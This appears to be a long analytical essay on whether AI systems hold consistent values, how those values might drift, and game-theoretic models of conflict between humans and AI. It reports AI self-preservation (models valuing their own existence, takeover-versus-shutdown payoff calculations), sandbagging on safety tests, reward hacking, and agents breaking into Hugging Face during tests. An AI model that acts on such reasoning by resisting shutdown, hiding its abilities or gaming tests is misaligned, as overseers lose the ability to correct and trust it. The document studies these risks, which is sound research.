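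A model can know what people value without acting on it. Human writing contains many kinds of motive, including greed and cruelty, so a model has to learn which of them to follow. Developers use people's ratings to teach it this, but ratings are also an incomplete measure, because they record people's approval of an answer, not its accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

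Learning from people seems more likely to prevent gross misunderstandings than subtle faults. A model that flatters its users or hides its mistakes may get good ratings for years, because the people rating it cannot easily tell.

### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, for many different pairs. From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each event, using the formula

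P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value of an event, σ is how much that value varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is a standard function that turns the result into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y on average, and σ is 1 for each, the model chooses x about 76% of the time.

One test of consistency is whether a model's preferences form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all groups of three options would form a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models were also more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, and report disturbing examples, including models that valued their own existence above human well-being.

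In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For example, if it would choose a treatment that eases a disease over another outcome, it should also choose one that cures the disease over that outcome. They took 100 of the original descriptions and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They then asked models to choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other events, repeating the question 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

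| OpenAI model | Comparisons passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The middle-sized model did best, so consistency did not increase steadily with size. The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. If the seven results differed and came in random order, a model would pass only once in 5,040 times. But a model also passes if it chooses the same event for every version, which reveals little about how well it tells good from better. The results suggest that models have real preferences but apply them unevenly.

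Other research suggests that models' answers depend partly on how researchers ask. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave consistent answers to mathematics questions but inconsistent ones about which emoji belonged with a tweet. That is weak evidence about values, since people might be inconsistent about emojis too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that models' answers to political and personality questionnaires can change with the language, the order of the questions and the answer options. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured persisted after translation into seven languages and changes of wording, so they were less fragile than those earlier results.

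It is also unclear whether a model's stated preferences affect what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models would do better work in return for outcomes they had ranked highly. Direct encouragement could change the quality of their work, but the paper concludes that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other situations. This is a stronger objection to the alarming findings in *Utility Engineering* than the inconsistencies are, because a model that claims to value its own existence above human lives is much less dangerous if it does nothing to protect itself.

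### Misconduct that spreads

A model without fixed values can still be unsafe, because training it on one kind of bad behaviour can affect many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists several kinds of narrow training that have caused it, including training on examples of harmful advice, unpopular artistic tastes and reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task properly. A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may therefore start to misbehave in unrelated ones.

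According to Ajayi and colleagues, many researchers now explain a model's good and bad behaviour by its character, the general personality it adopts. On this view, rewarding a model for cheating could strengthen a dishonest character that also affects how it treats users. This would make small errors in a reward function more serious, though the same effect could help developers spread good behaviour. The experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not how often ordinary training causes them.

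The clearest case of this kind outside an experiment came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack and that agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

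That motive is more consistent with the mechanisms above than with hostility to people. The agents seem to have cared about their scores, while OpenAI also wanted them to respect the limits of the test. They could harm Hugging Face without having been given a wish to harm it. But motives are hard to establish from an AI system's behaviour and written reasoning, and agents that attack computers as part of a test may be unusually likely to attack other computers.

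In early 2025, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that there had been few signs of AI systems drifting into goals that conflict with human ones. Chan and colleagues now report that systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Most of this behavior falls far short of a lasting plan to take control, which would require an AI to pursue the same aim through many different situations. The inconsistencies that Ajayi and colleagues found are therefore somewhat reassuring. However, all three models in the table became more consistent when they had time to reason, and AI companies are building systems that reason for longer.

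## Whether AI values would drift further than those of human descendants

AI systems that start out with human values might lose them, but so might human descendants. Few people today worship the gods of their distant ancestors or obey their elders as those ancestors did. Hanson argues that human values would keep changing without AI, and asks why people should fear the change more if AI causes it.

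### Hanson's comparison

*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Hanson, 2023) assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, that they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that technological and economic change will probably speed up more than 50-fold in the next century or so. If all three assumptions are right, people's descendants will be more powerful and will soon have very different values, perhaps soon enough to be in conflict with people alive today.

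Hanson thinks this is close to the most dramatic AI scenario, in which one system suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He sees three main differences. AI descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, the change happens faster, at a speed he finds implausible, and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. A commenter on the post objected that Hanson does not clearly list the death of all humans as a difference.

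Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is "othering", which *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) describes as marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. Evolution gave people a fear of strange and powerful rivals, but in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that future AI systems are descendants, not rivals. People now pass on more of their behaviour through culture than through DNA, and developers are giving AI systems human culture, including friendship, music, law and democracy. He compares opponents of AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those at home. Nobody lives in space yet, so any future inhabitants would be descendants of people now on Earth.

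Hanson's comparison of AI with human descendants is a good answer to anyone who objects to AI only because it is unfamiliar. He also says that natural selection favours caring about descendants however strange they are, but people don't have to want what natural selection favours. They use contraception, for example. The comparison also holds only if AI systems would carry on enough of human culture to count as descendants, which his critics doubt.

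### Change by the year or by the doubling

Takeoff speed matters a great deal if values change with each doubling of the economy, as Hanson assumes, and much less if they change at a steady rate per year. Suppose values now shift by one unit every 15 years, his figure for the current doubling time, and takeoff then cuts the doubling time to three months. Values would then shift by one unit every three months under Hanson's assumption, but still by one unit every 15 years if the yearly rate is steady.

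| Shift in values | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 years, if values change by the year | 2 | 2 |
| Over 30 years, if they change by the doubling | 2 | 120 |
| While the economy grows 1,000-fold, if they change by the year | 10 | 0.2 |
| While the economy grows 1,000-fold, if they change by the doubling | 10 | 10 |

If values change with each doubling of the economy, the speed of takeoff does not affect what they are by the time the economy is 1,000 times larger. But a fast takeoff fits that change into two and a half years instead of 150, so people alive today have to live with it. If values change with each passing year instead, a fast takeoff gives people enormous new powers while their values stay almost the same.

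In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases two of Hanson's debates. In his account, Hanson thinks people adopt values that suit their circumstances. Foragers took on new values when they became farmers, and growing wealth has since brought some of the older values back. This suggests that values follow the economy. But Guive Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and faster economic growth does not make human generations turn over faster.

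AI companies can replace a model within months, so AI values could change with each doubling of the economy, while human values would still change mostly with calendar time. In a fast takeoff, AI values could move much further from today's values within a decade than human values would, even if they started out no stranger. Hanson's comparison works better over centuries than over the period that people alive today worry about most.

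Hanson's assumption is also hard to test, because nobody has a scale for measuring how much values change. He estimates that the farming economy doubled about every 1,000 years. An 80-year life today covers about five doublings, so by his assumption it should bring as much change in values as 5,000 years of farming did.

Lantz paraphrases a debate between Hanson and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who expects AI to destroy everything of value. Hanson said that change would not happen faster than "we" can adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson answered that he meant whoever dominates the economy. If AI systems dominate it, Hanson's claim gives people little assurance that they could adapt in time.

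### How much room AI values have to move

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, breaks Hanson's argument into three steps:

1. People fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to kill and steal, and more likely to create a future with almost no value.
2. Both beliefs are false.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

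Carlsmith focuses on the second step. To defend it, Hanson must show that AI systems will be more like people than his opponents expect, or that future humans will be less like today's people than they expect. Carlsmith finds the first claim poorly supported and the second more interesting.

Hanson argues that AI systems will resemble humans because companies will design them to fill human roles. In Lantz's paraphrase, he compares this to raising children, who act as if they shared their parents' values until they eventually do. Carlsmith replies that Hanson moves too quickly from fitting into the human economy to having human-like values. The CoinRun agents, for example, did what their developers wanted until someone moved the coin. Carlsmith adds that Hanson assumes laws will still protect people when AI systems hold most of the hard power.

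In the other debate, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that biology constrains human values, whereas an AI could value anything. She also thought that core values such as enjoying happiness had changed much less than the customs that serve them. Hanson replied that anthropology shows that people are highly adaptable, and that the ancients cared far less about happiness than people do now. He doubted that people know which of their values are fundamental, such as whether they want profit in order to be liked or the reverse.

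The anthropological evidence supports less than Hanson needs, because every culture studied consisted of people with human bodies, human childhoods and much the same brains. The variety among these cultures shows only how far values can move when all of that stays fixed. Hanson partly concedes this in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, where he says that AI systems that do not copy human brains could be stranger than those that do, and so more culturally distant from people.

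AI values could therefore probably drift further than human values could. How far they would drift depends on how developers train AI systems and which systems spread.

### Killing people and disliking their successors

Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that human values might drift so far that later humans would create a world worthless by today's standards. He thinks this would be a reason to steer human values too, not a reason to worry less about AI.

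The comparison with human value drift would also address only part of the worry. People who fear AI expect it to kill those now alive and, separately, to create a future with little value. Drift in human values resembles only the second danger. Someone can accept that their great-grandchildren will have repugnant opinions and still object to being murdered by a human or an AI. As Carlsmith says, it is reasonable to fear a man who differs from you in liking to kill.

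On the first danger, Hanson replies that anyone who fears AI more than human descendants must believe the descendants would be much less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed far faster than it does now. He asks how sure they are of this. Young adults have always been able to overpower the old in their own communities and have seldom killed them, but conquerors from unfamiliar cultures have killed the people they overpowered much more often. Descendants who changed as fast as Hanson expects might behave more like those conquerors.

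Hanson points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not force Greek values on them. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have their own values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from wanting it. Carlsmith proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would approve of modern values after learning the facts and thinking them over. If Aristotle could be persuaded that slavery is wrong, then he would have acted against his own deeper values by preventing its abolition.

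Mowshowitz thinks the average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and endorse most of the changes since their time. Hanson lists what they would regret, including neglected gods and family lines, disrespect for elders, promiscuity and the domination of nature. He also thinks argument has played only a small part in changing values. If he is right, earlier people would not have reached later values by thinking harder. Carlsmith objects that, in that case, Hanson is recommending a future that people today would find horrifying even after they fully understood it.

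In another essay in the series, Carlsmith applies a common argument about AI to human beings. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile. If a powerful AI had every human value except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated forever. But this argument applies to differences of any size, so it also implies that most people, given unlimited power, would ruin the future by one another's standards. For example, utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible agree about most everyday choices with those who want as little suffering as possible. With unlimited power, however, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it.

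Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would create a good future. But if people's values can differ that much without disaster, AI values may not have to match human values exactly. Someone who trusts human descendants but not AI has to explain which differences matter.

### Selection among minds that can be copied

Even if every AI system began with good values, competition could change which values were common. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had chosen this for humanity.

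Digital minds could evolve much faster than humans, because their owners, or the minds themselves, could copy and edit them. Assadi suggests that the minds might become more focused, enjoy work more or become more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious altogether if consciousness did not help them compete.

Even small differences in how AI systems spend their income are enough to change which values are most common among them. Suppose there is room for a fixed number of systems, and 99% of them spend 5% of their income on human welfare. The other 1% spend everything on making successors, so each makes about 5% more of them. After 90 rounds of copying, the two groups are equal in size. After 180 rounds, 99% of systems spend nothing on people. This reversal takes 15 years if each round takes a month, but would take 4,500 years if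 each took 25 years, roughly a human generation. It could follow even a smooth takeoff, because no system has to turn against people or gain a decisive lead.

Selection would not necessarily remove everything people care about. Hanson expects AI systems to want to be liked, for much the same reasons people do. He dismisses an AI that cares only about making paperclips as a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary setting would favour. Assadi agrees that competition has produced many good things, but sees no reason why the most competitive future should also be the best.

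If the caring systems in the example spent nothing on people until the competition was over, they would also leave as many successors as the others, so selection would not remove their values. But people might have to wait a long time for any benefit.

Competition also seems weaker today than this argument implies. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for example, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. He says such freedom may not last, because it depends on people being rich enough to afford inefficient choices and on technology changing too quickly for any set of institutions to win before conditions change. A fast takeoff might therefore delay selection among institutions until technology levelled off, but it would not delay selection among AI systems that could produce many generations within a single stage of technology.

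### The price of stopping selection

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban profitable but unwanted practices. Countries could agree to restrain themselves, as they did in limiting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

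If nothing else could stop selection, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who puts the three at 80%, 70% and 60% gets 34%. The figure should be lower if human extinction or an AI takeover might come first.

AI could also help to preserve values. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age, that they could store complicated values without copying errors, and that people could reset a system whose goals had drifted. Easy copying, which otherwise speeds up selection, would then help to prevent it. A group of people could choose goals once and have AI systems enforce them indefinitely.

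The danger is that they would choose badly. A world government could become a tyranny and, without rivals, could survive even if its economy and science stagnated. Hanson also fears that a civilisation determined to control its descendants would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson asks what would have happened if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like.

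*A Model of Value Drift* describes the choice mathematically. Each generation can make an irreversible decision or leave it to the next, which will know more but may want something different. For example, if waiting one generation reduces the expected loss from ignorance by 4 units but adds 1 unit of loss from changed preferences, the present generation should wait. If the numbers are reversed, it should decide now.

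Carlsmith argues that people can try to prevent a worthless future and still leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection. That would mean protecting the conditions for reflection while leaving most of its conclusions open. But in the monthly copying example, people would have only seven and a half years to agree on such protections before the systems that spent nothing on human welfare became the majority.

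## When differing values lead to conflict

People and AI systems could want very different things without going to war over them. "War" here means any attempt to settle a dispute by force, such as an AI disabling the people who could switch it off or a government bombing data centres. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer some peaceful way of dividing it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen anyway, and writers on AI have borrowed his answer.

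In Fearon's example, two sides have $100 to divide. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Economists call this $30 the disagreement point, which is what a side gets if bargaining fails. The same reasoning applies if the stake is worth 1, the first side wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂. Both sides then prefer peace as long as the first side's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

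Opposed values can explain a dispute, but not why it turns violent. Even an AI that cared nothing for people could lose chips and power stations in a fight, so it might prefer a deal. Fearon found three reasons why rational opponents might still fail to reach one: they hide information, they cannot commit to keeping the deal, or they cannot divide what they want.

Fearon thought indivisible stakes were the least convincing explanation for war between rational opponents. Two princes cannot share a throne, but one can pay the other to give up his claim. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argued that even when the stakes are indivisible, the underlying problem is commitment. If each prince would win a war half the time, they could toss a coin instead and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. The power to switch off an AI may look just as indivisible,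 but there too the underlying problem would be making the loser keep the bargain.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

If both sides in Fearon's example are sure they will win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

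Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and Japan would have weakened its attack by explaining how it planned to win.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026) that such failures are especially likely between humans and AI systems with broadly human-level abilities. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do and to interpret how they work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An AI could also face Japan's problem, because if it proved that it could break into a power grid, engineers would close the gap it had used.

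Mohseni shows how safety testing could make the problem worse. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are not too common and can hide their abilities with little loss to themselves, every highly capable AI that values continuing to operate has a reason to do badly on the tests, including one with good values. People then learn little about an AI's abilities from a poor result, or about its values from evidence that it hid those abilities.

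Developers have one advantage over generals because they can run copies of an AI thousands of times under controlled conditions, so Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI abilities. But better information prevents only the wars that ignorance would have caused. Powell points out that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain of Hitler's aims, because it was unwilling to satisfy them. Accurate tests could similarly convince people that an AI is about to become too strong to control, which would give them a reason to act at once.

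### A promise that the stronger side would not keep

A commitment problem can keep two sides from making peace even if they know everything about each other. If one side is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later.

Suppose humans and an AI have a stake of 1 to divide in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets the stake in both, and it reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Humans would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second.

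If humans fight now, they can expect 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, minus 0.2 in costs, or 1.6. If they wait, they can get at most the whole first stake, worth 1. A war in the second period would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to them, so the AI need not offer them more than that. Humans therefore do better by fighting now, since waiting yields at most 1.1.

An early war leaves both sides worse off than a peaceful split would. The AI gets nothing on average from the war, since its 10% chance of winning just covers its costs. If humans instead took 0.9 of the stake in each period and left the AI 0.1, humans would get 1.8 in total and the AI 0.2. But in the second period the AI could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.1. Humans know this in advance, so they fight early. As Fearon stresses, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not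 fear a later attack.

The result depends on how far the humans' chances fall and, in some cases, on who sets the terms in the second period.

| Humans' later chance of winning | Fight now | Wait, if the AI sets the later terms | Wait, if humans set them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Waiting is worth more in the last column because humans then only have to offer the AI what it could get by fighting, and they keep the rest.

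### Why the speed of takeoff matters

Powell found a general condition for this kind of war. Bargaining must break down if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In the first row of the table, the AI's expected gain from fighting rises from 0 to 0.7, while the two sides would save only 0.4 by keeping the peace. In the last row, that gain rises only to 0.1. A takeoff that shifts power within months is therefore more dangerous than one that gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain gradually.

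However, a slower shift is not always safe. If the example lasted ten periods and the humans' chance of winning fell once, from 0.9 to 0.8, fighting at the start would yield 8. Waiting would yield at most 7.3 if the AI set all the later terms, or 9.1 if humans did. Small losses also add up, so humans who foresee a long series of them and care about the distant future almost as much as the present may fight at the first one. A slow takeoff helps most if people use the time to improve their later position.

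There are few direct historical tests. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid shifts in economic power between states "exceedingly rare". If AI progress accelerated as sharply as some takeoff models predict, it could produce such a shift.

In Mohseni's model, humans can prevent their own decline without starting a war by halting the transition to more capable AI. This keeps the current arrangement but may give up benefits that both sides would have enjoyed. If the AI could commit in advance to later terms, humans would halt only when no such benefits were available. Mohseni argues that people should set up any such commitment while they can still stop the transition, because a stronger AI could demand better terms for itself.

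The rising side can also make itself less threatening. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. Goldstein's proposal to cap improvements in AI abilities would have a similar effect, but somebody would have to enforce the cap against companies that could profit by breaking it.

Concessions can shift power, for example when a country gives up a mountain pass or a company lets an AI run its data centres. Powell describes an earlier model of Fearon's in which the two sides never fight if each concession changes the balance only slightly. The rising side keeps asking for a little more, and its opponent never finds the next demand worth fighting over. People could lose control in this way without anyone using force. But a single concession that greatly changed the balance could start a war.

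Powell also describes a reason for war that does not require a shift in power. Deterring an opponent costs money every year, and eliminating that opponent might be cheaper. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Suppose that in the two-period example humans kept a 0.9 chance of winning, but had to spend 0.3 of the stake each period on guarding against the AI. Peace would then be worth at most 1.4 to them, less than the 1.6 they could expect from fighting. If AI systems always needed expensive supervision, some people would probably make the same calculation.

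All of this assumes that victory lasts. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. This objection is serious for AI because people who destroyed a dangerous system would still know how to build another. If victory in the first period gave humans only that period's stake, and an equally strong AI then appeared, fighting would yield 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Waiting would be better, since it would yield up to 1.1. An early attack makes sense only if it also prevents the next AI from growing strong.

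### An AI that expects its developers to replace it

An AI can also be the side whose power is about to fall. Companies retrain and replace their models within months, and a replaced model may have no way to pursue its goals.

In the same two-period example, suppose an AI would win with probability 0.7 today but will have no power in the second period. Fighting now yields 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2, and no first-period offer is worth more than 1, so it fights. If its chance of winning today were 0.5, fighting would yield 0.8, and humans could prevent war only by giving it at least four-fifths of the first period's stake. If its chance were 0.1, fighting would yield nothing. An AI therefore has a reason to fight early only if it gains a good chance of winning before its developers replace it.

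Humans and AI systems could both be right to believe that waiting would weaken their position, because AI systems as a group may be gaining power while each individual model is about to lose its own. A credible promise to preserve old models or their goals might make an early attack less attractive to those models.

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most writers on AI risk have neglected the danger that an AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. They worry instead that an AI will carry out its task in some harmful way that nobody foresaw. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, agree with Totschnig's later warning that trying to keep an AI under control could bring about the catastrophe that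 control is meant to prevent. But less control would make it easier for an AI with bad goals to attack. Whether tighter control makes war more or less likely depends on whether it reduces the AI's chance of winning by more than it increases the AI's reasons to fight.

Even a stable balance of power can be dangerous when one side gains a lot by attacking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful division is stable if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. With costs of 0.1 each, a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 would be enough. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it is more likely to make other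 disputes harder to settle. The advantage of striking first could matter more with AI if a system could copy itself out of its operators' reach in minutes, and the operators could stop it only by acting first.

### The confrontation game

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI that might face a shutdown would do better to seize control. In each period the AI earns a reward r, and its operators then shut it down permanently with probability p. The AI values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 means that it is patient. If it never resists, it can expect a total of

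r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it seizes control immediately, it pays a cost C, earns nothing else in that period and then collects r in every later period. This is worth

−C + γr / (1 − γ)

With r at 1, γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth 50.25 and a takeover is worth 99 − C. The AI therefore gains by seizing control if C, the loss from doing so, is less than 48.75, or about 49 periods of reward. This threshold depends heavily on the AI's patience and the risk of shutdown.

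| Patience (γ) | Shutdown risk per period | A takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Never pays |

Saklakov then lets humans respond by trusting the AI or shutting it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. He describes most of the payoffs in words instead of numbers.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
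|---|---|---|
| Humans trust the AI | High for both | Very low for humans; the AI gets the value of a takeover |
| Humans shut it down first | Moderate for humans; zero for the AI | Low for both |

He concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off seizing control. If it would be better off, it attacks whenever humans trust it, so humans who know this shut it down first. This shows that mutual trust would break down. But his further claim that both sides end up fighting depends on the AI's payoff from losing a fight, which he doesn't quantify. If that payoff is below zero, the value of a quiet shutdown, the AI should submit once humans move against it.

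The payoffs also allow a war that neither side wants. Suppose the AI would lose by attacking humans who trusted it, but would rather resist a shutdown than accept one. If each side expects the other to strike, each does best by striking. Good values might not be enough to keep the peace if people could not tell that the AI had them. An AI willing to accept a shutdown would avoid this kind of war.

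The alarming result depends largely on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If failure left the AI with nothing, a patient AI facing a 1% risk of shutdown would need at least a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. The shutdown risk in the model is also fixed, whereas real operators would probably be less likely to shut down a system that behaved well.

Most importantly, the two sides in the game cannot bargain. If humans doubled the AI's reward for as long as it ran, cooperation would be worth 100.5 to it, more than the 99 it could get from a takeover without losses. An AI might gain much more than its usual reward by taking over, and then humans would have to offer more. Even so, the game shows when an AI would prefer a takeover to its current treatment, but explaining why the two sides could not agree on better treatment requires one of Fearon's reasons.

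### Where the comparison with states may fail

Fearon's framework treats each side as a single decision-maker, but AI systems may not act as one. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, a large minority did not join in. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum exchange about *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* finds it plausible that a powerful, unified agent with no concern for people would try to take control of them, but thinks the outcome becomes hard to predict if the AI systems are not unified or are only partly misaligned.

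If AI systems were divided, they would probably be weaker in a war, and humans could seek help from some of them against others. But peace would also be harder to make, because a promise from one AI would not bind the rest. Saklakov conjectures that a single system with something to gain from seizing power could draw all the others into a conflict.

Humans also have conflicting interests among themselves. Fearon leaves out of his analysis leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the harm, though he considers them very important in practice. Powell shows that a government may reject a good settlement if winning a war would help it stay in power. Similarly, a company might keep running an AI that endangered everyone, because stopping would end its business, while most of the risk of continuing would fall on other people.

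An AI may also lack the lasting goals that make a takeover worthwhile. In Saklakov's game, an AI that faces a 1% risk of shutdown gains from a takeover only if γ is above 0.91, even when the takeover costs nothing. Current language models often give inconsistent answers about their preferences, which makes a long-term plan for war less likely. This protection could weaken as companies train AI systems to work towards a goal for weeks or months. It also doesn't protect against agents that do serious damage while pursuing a short-term goal, such as a high test score.

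*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that predicting any particular war is like predicting a coin toss. Goldstein's argument is therefore best understood as a reason to think war between humans and AI is more likely than the costs of fighting alone would suggest, but we cannot derive a probability from it.

The hope that the damage from war will deter both sides depends on war damaging both. Suppose an AI could win with probability 0.99 and would lose only a thousandth of the stake by fighting. It would then refuse any settlement that gave it less than 98.9% of the stake, leaving humans with at most 1.1%. Mohseni expects the losses that humans can inflict to shrink relative to what AI can produce, which would bring the two sides closer to this situation. A peaceful settlement would still be possible, and a small share of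 a much larger economy might be worth more than everything people own today. But fear of war would no longer give the AI a reason to offer humans more.

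## Whether trade and law could keep the transition peaceful

People with very different values often live in peace because they gain more from trade and a shared legal system than from fighting. Several writers think the same could be true of people and AI systems, even if nobody works out how to give AI the right goals.

### Law without shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares building AI systems with choosing a country to live in. Someone forced to emigrate would care much more about friends, low prices, demand for their skills and safety from theft than about how the locals answer surveys about values. As long as AI systems are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson thinks people should want them to be able and law-abiding trading partners. Later, he expects people to have few skills to offer and to be more like retirees, who mainly need a country that respects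 their property. He expects the economy to be so rich by then that people could live comfortably on income from what they own.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests why AI systems might keep respecting the property of people who could not defend it. Law works because the members of a large group commit to siding with whoever is attacked, so any gang that robs the weak faces a much stronger coalition. To overcome that coalition, plotters have to recruit a majority without anyone reporting them. If they must approach 50 others and each has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, it stays secret only 8% of the time. Many potential recruits would also worry about being in the next minority to be robbed.

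Neither reason depends on kindness, but the post gives two conditions under which the protection fails. The first is that one AI is more powerful than everyone else combined, so it needs no recruits. The second is that an obvious line separates people from AI systems. The AI systems may then all expect one another to take the same side, and may see robbing people as a special case that sets no precedent. Copies of one model could also agree on a plot much more easily than 50 independent strangers. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes blurring the line by using the same institutions to keep peace between people and AI systems as within each group.

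One commenter on Hanson's 2009 post asked why developers who could make AI systems value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that trading with the world economy is worth far less than having the whole economy want to please you. Both are good reasons to prefer shared values if developers can achieve them. If they can't, Hanson's proposal is more useful, because an AI with bad values may still obey a law that its peers enforce.

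### Contract and property rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes conflict more likely. An AI system is legally property, so the company that owns it can shut it down or reprogram it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the AI gains by resisting. In their model, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

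Threatening to punish a disobedient AI would add little, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, because it would benefit the AI only at people's expense, and people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI systems became more capable. The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

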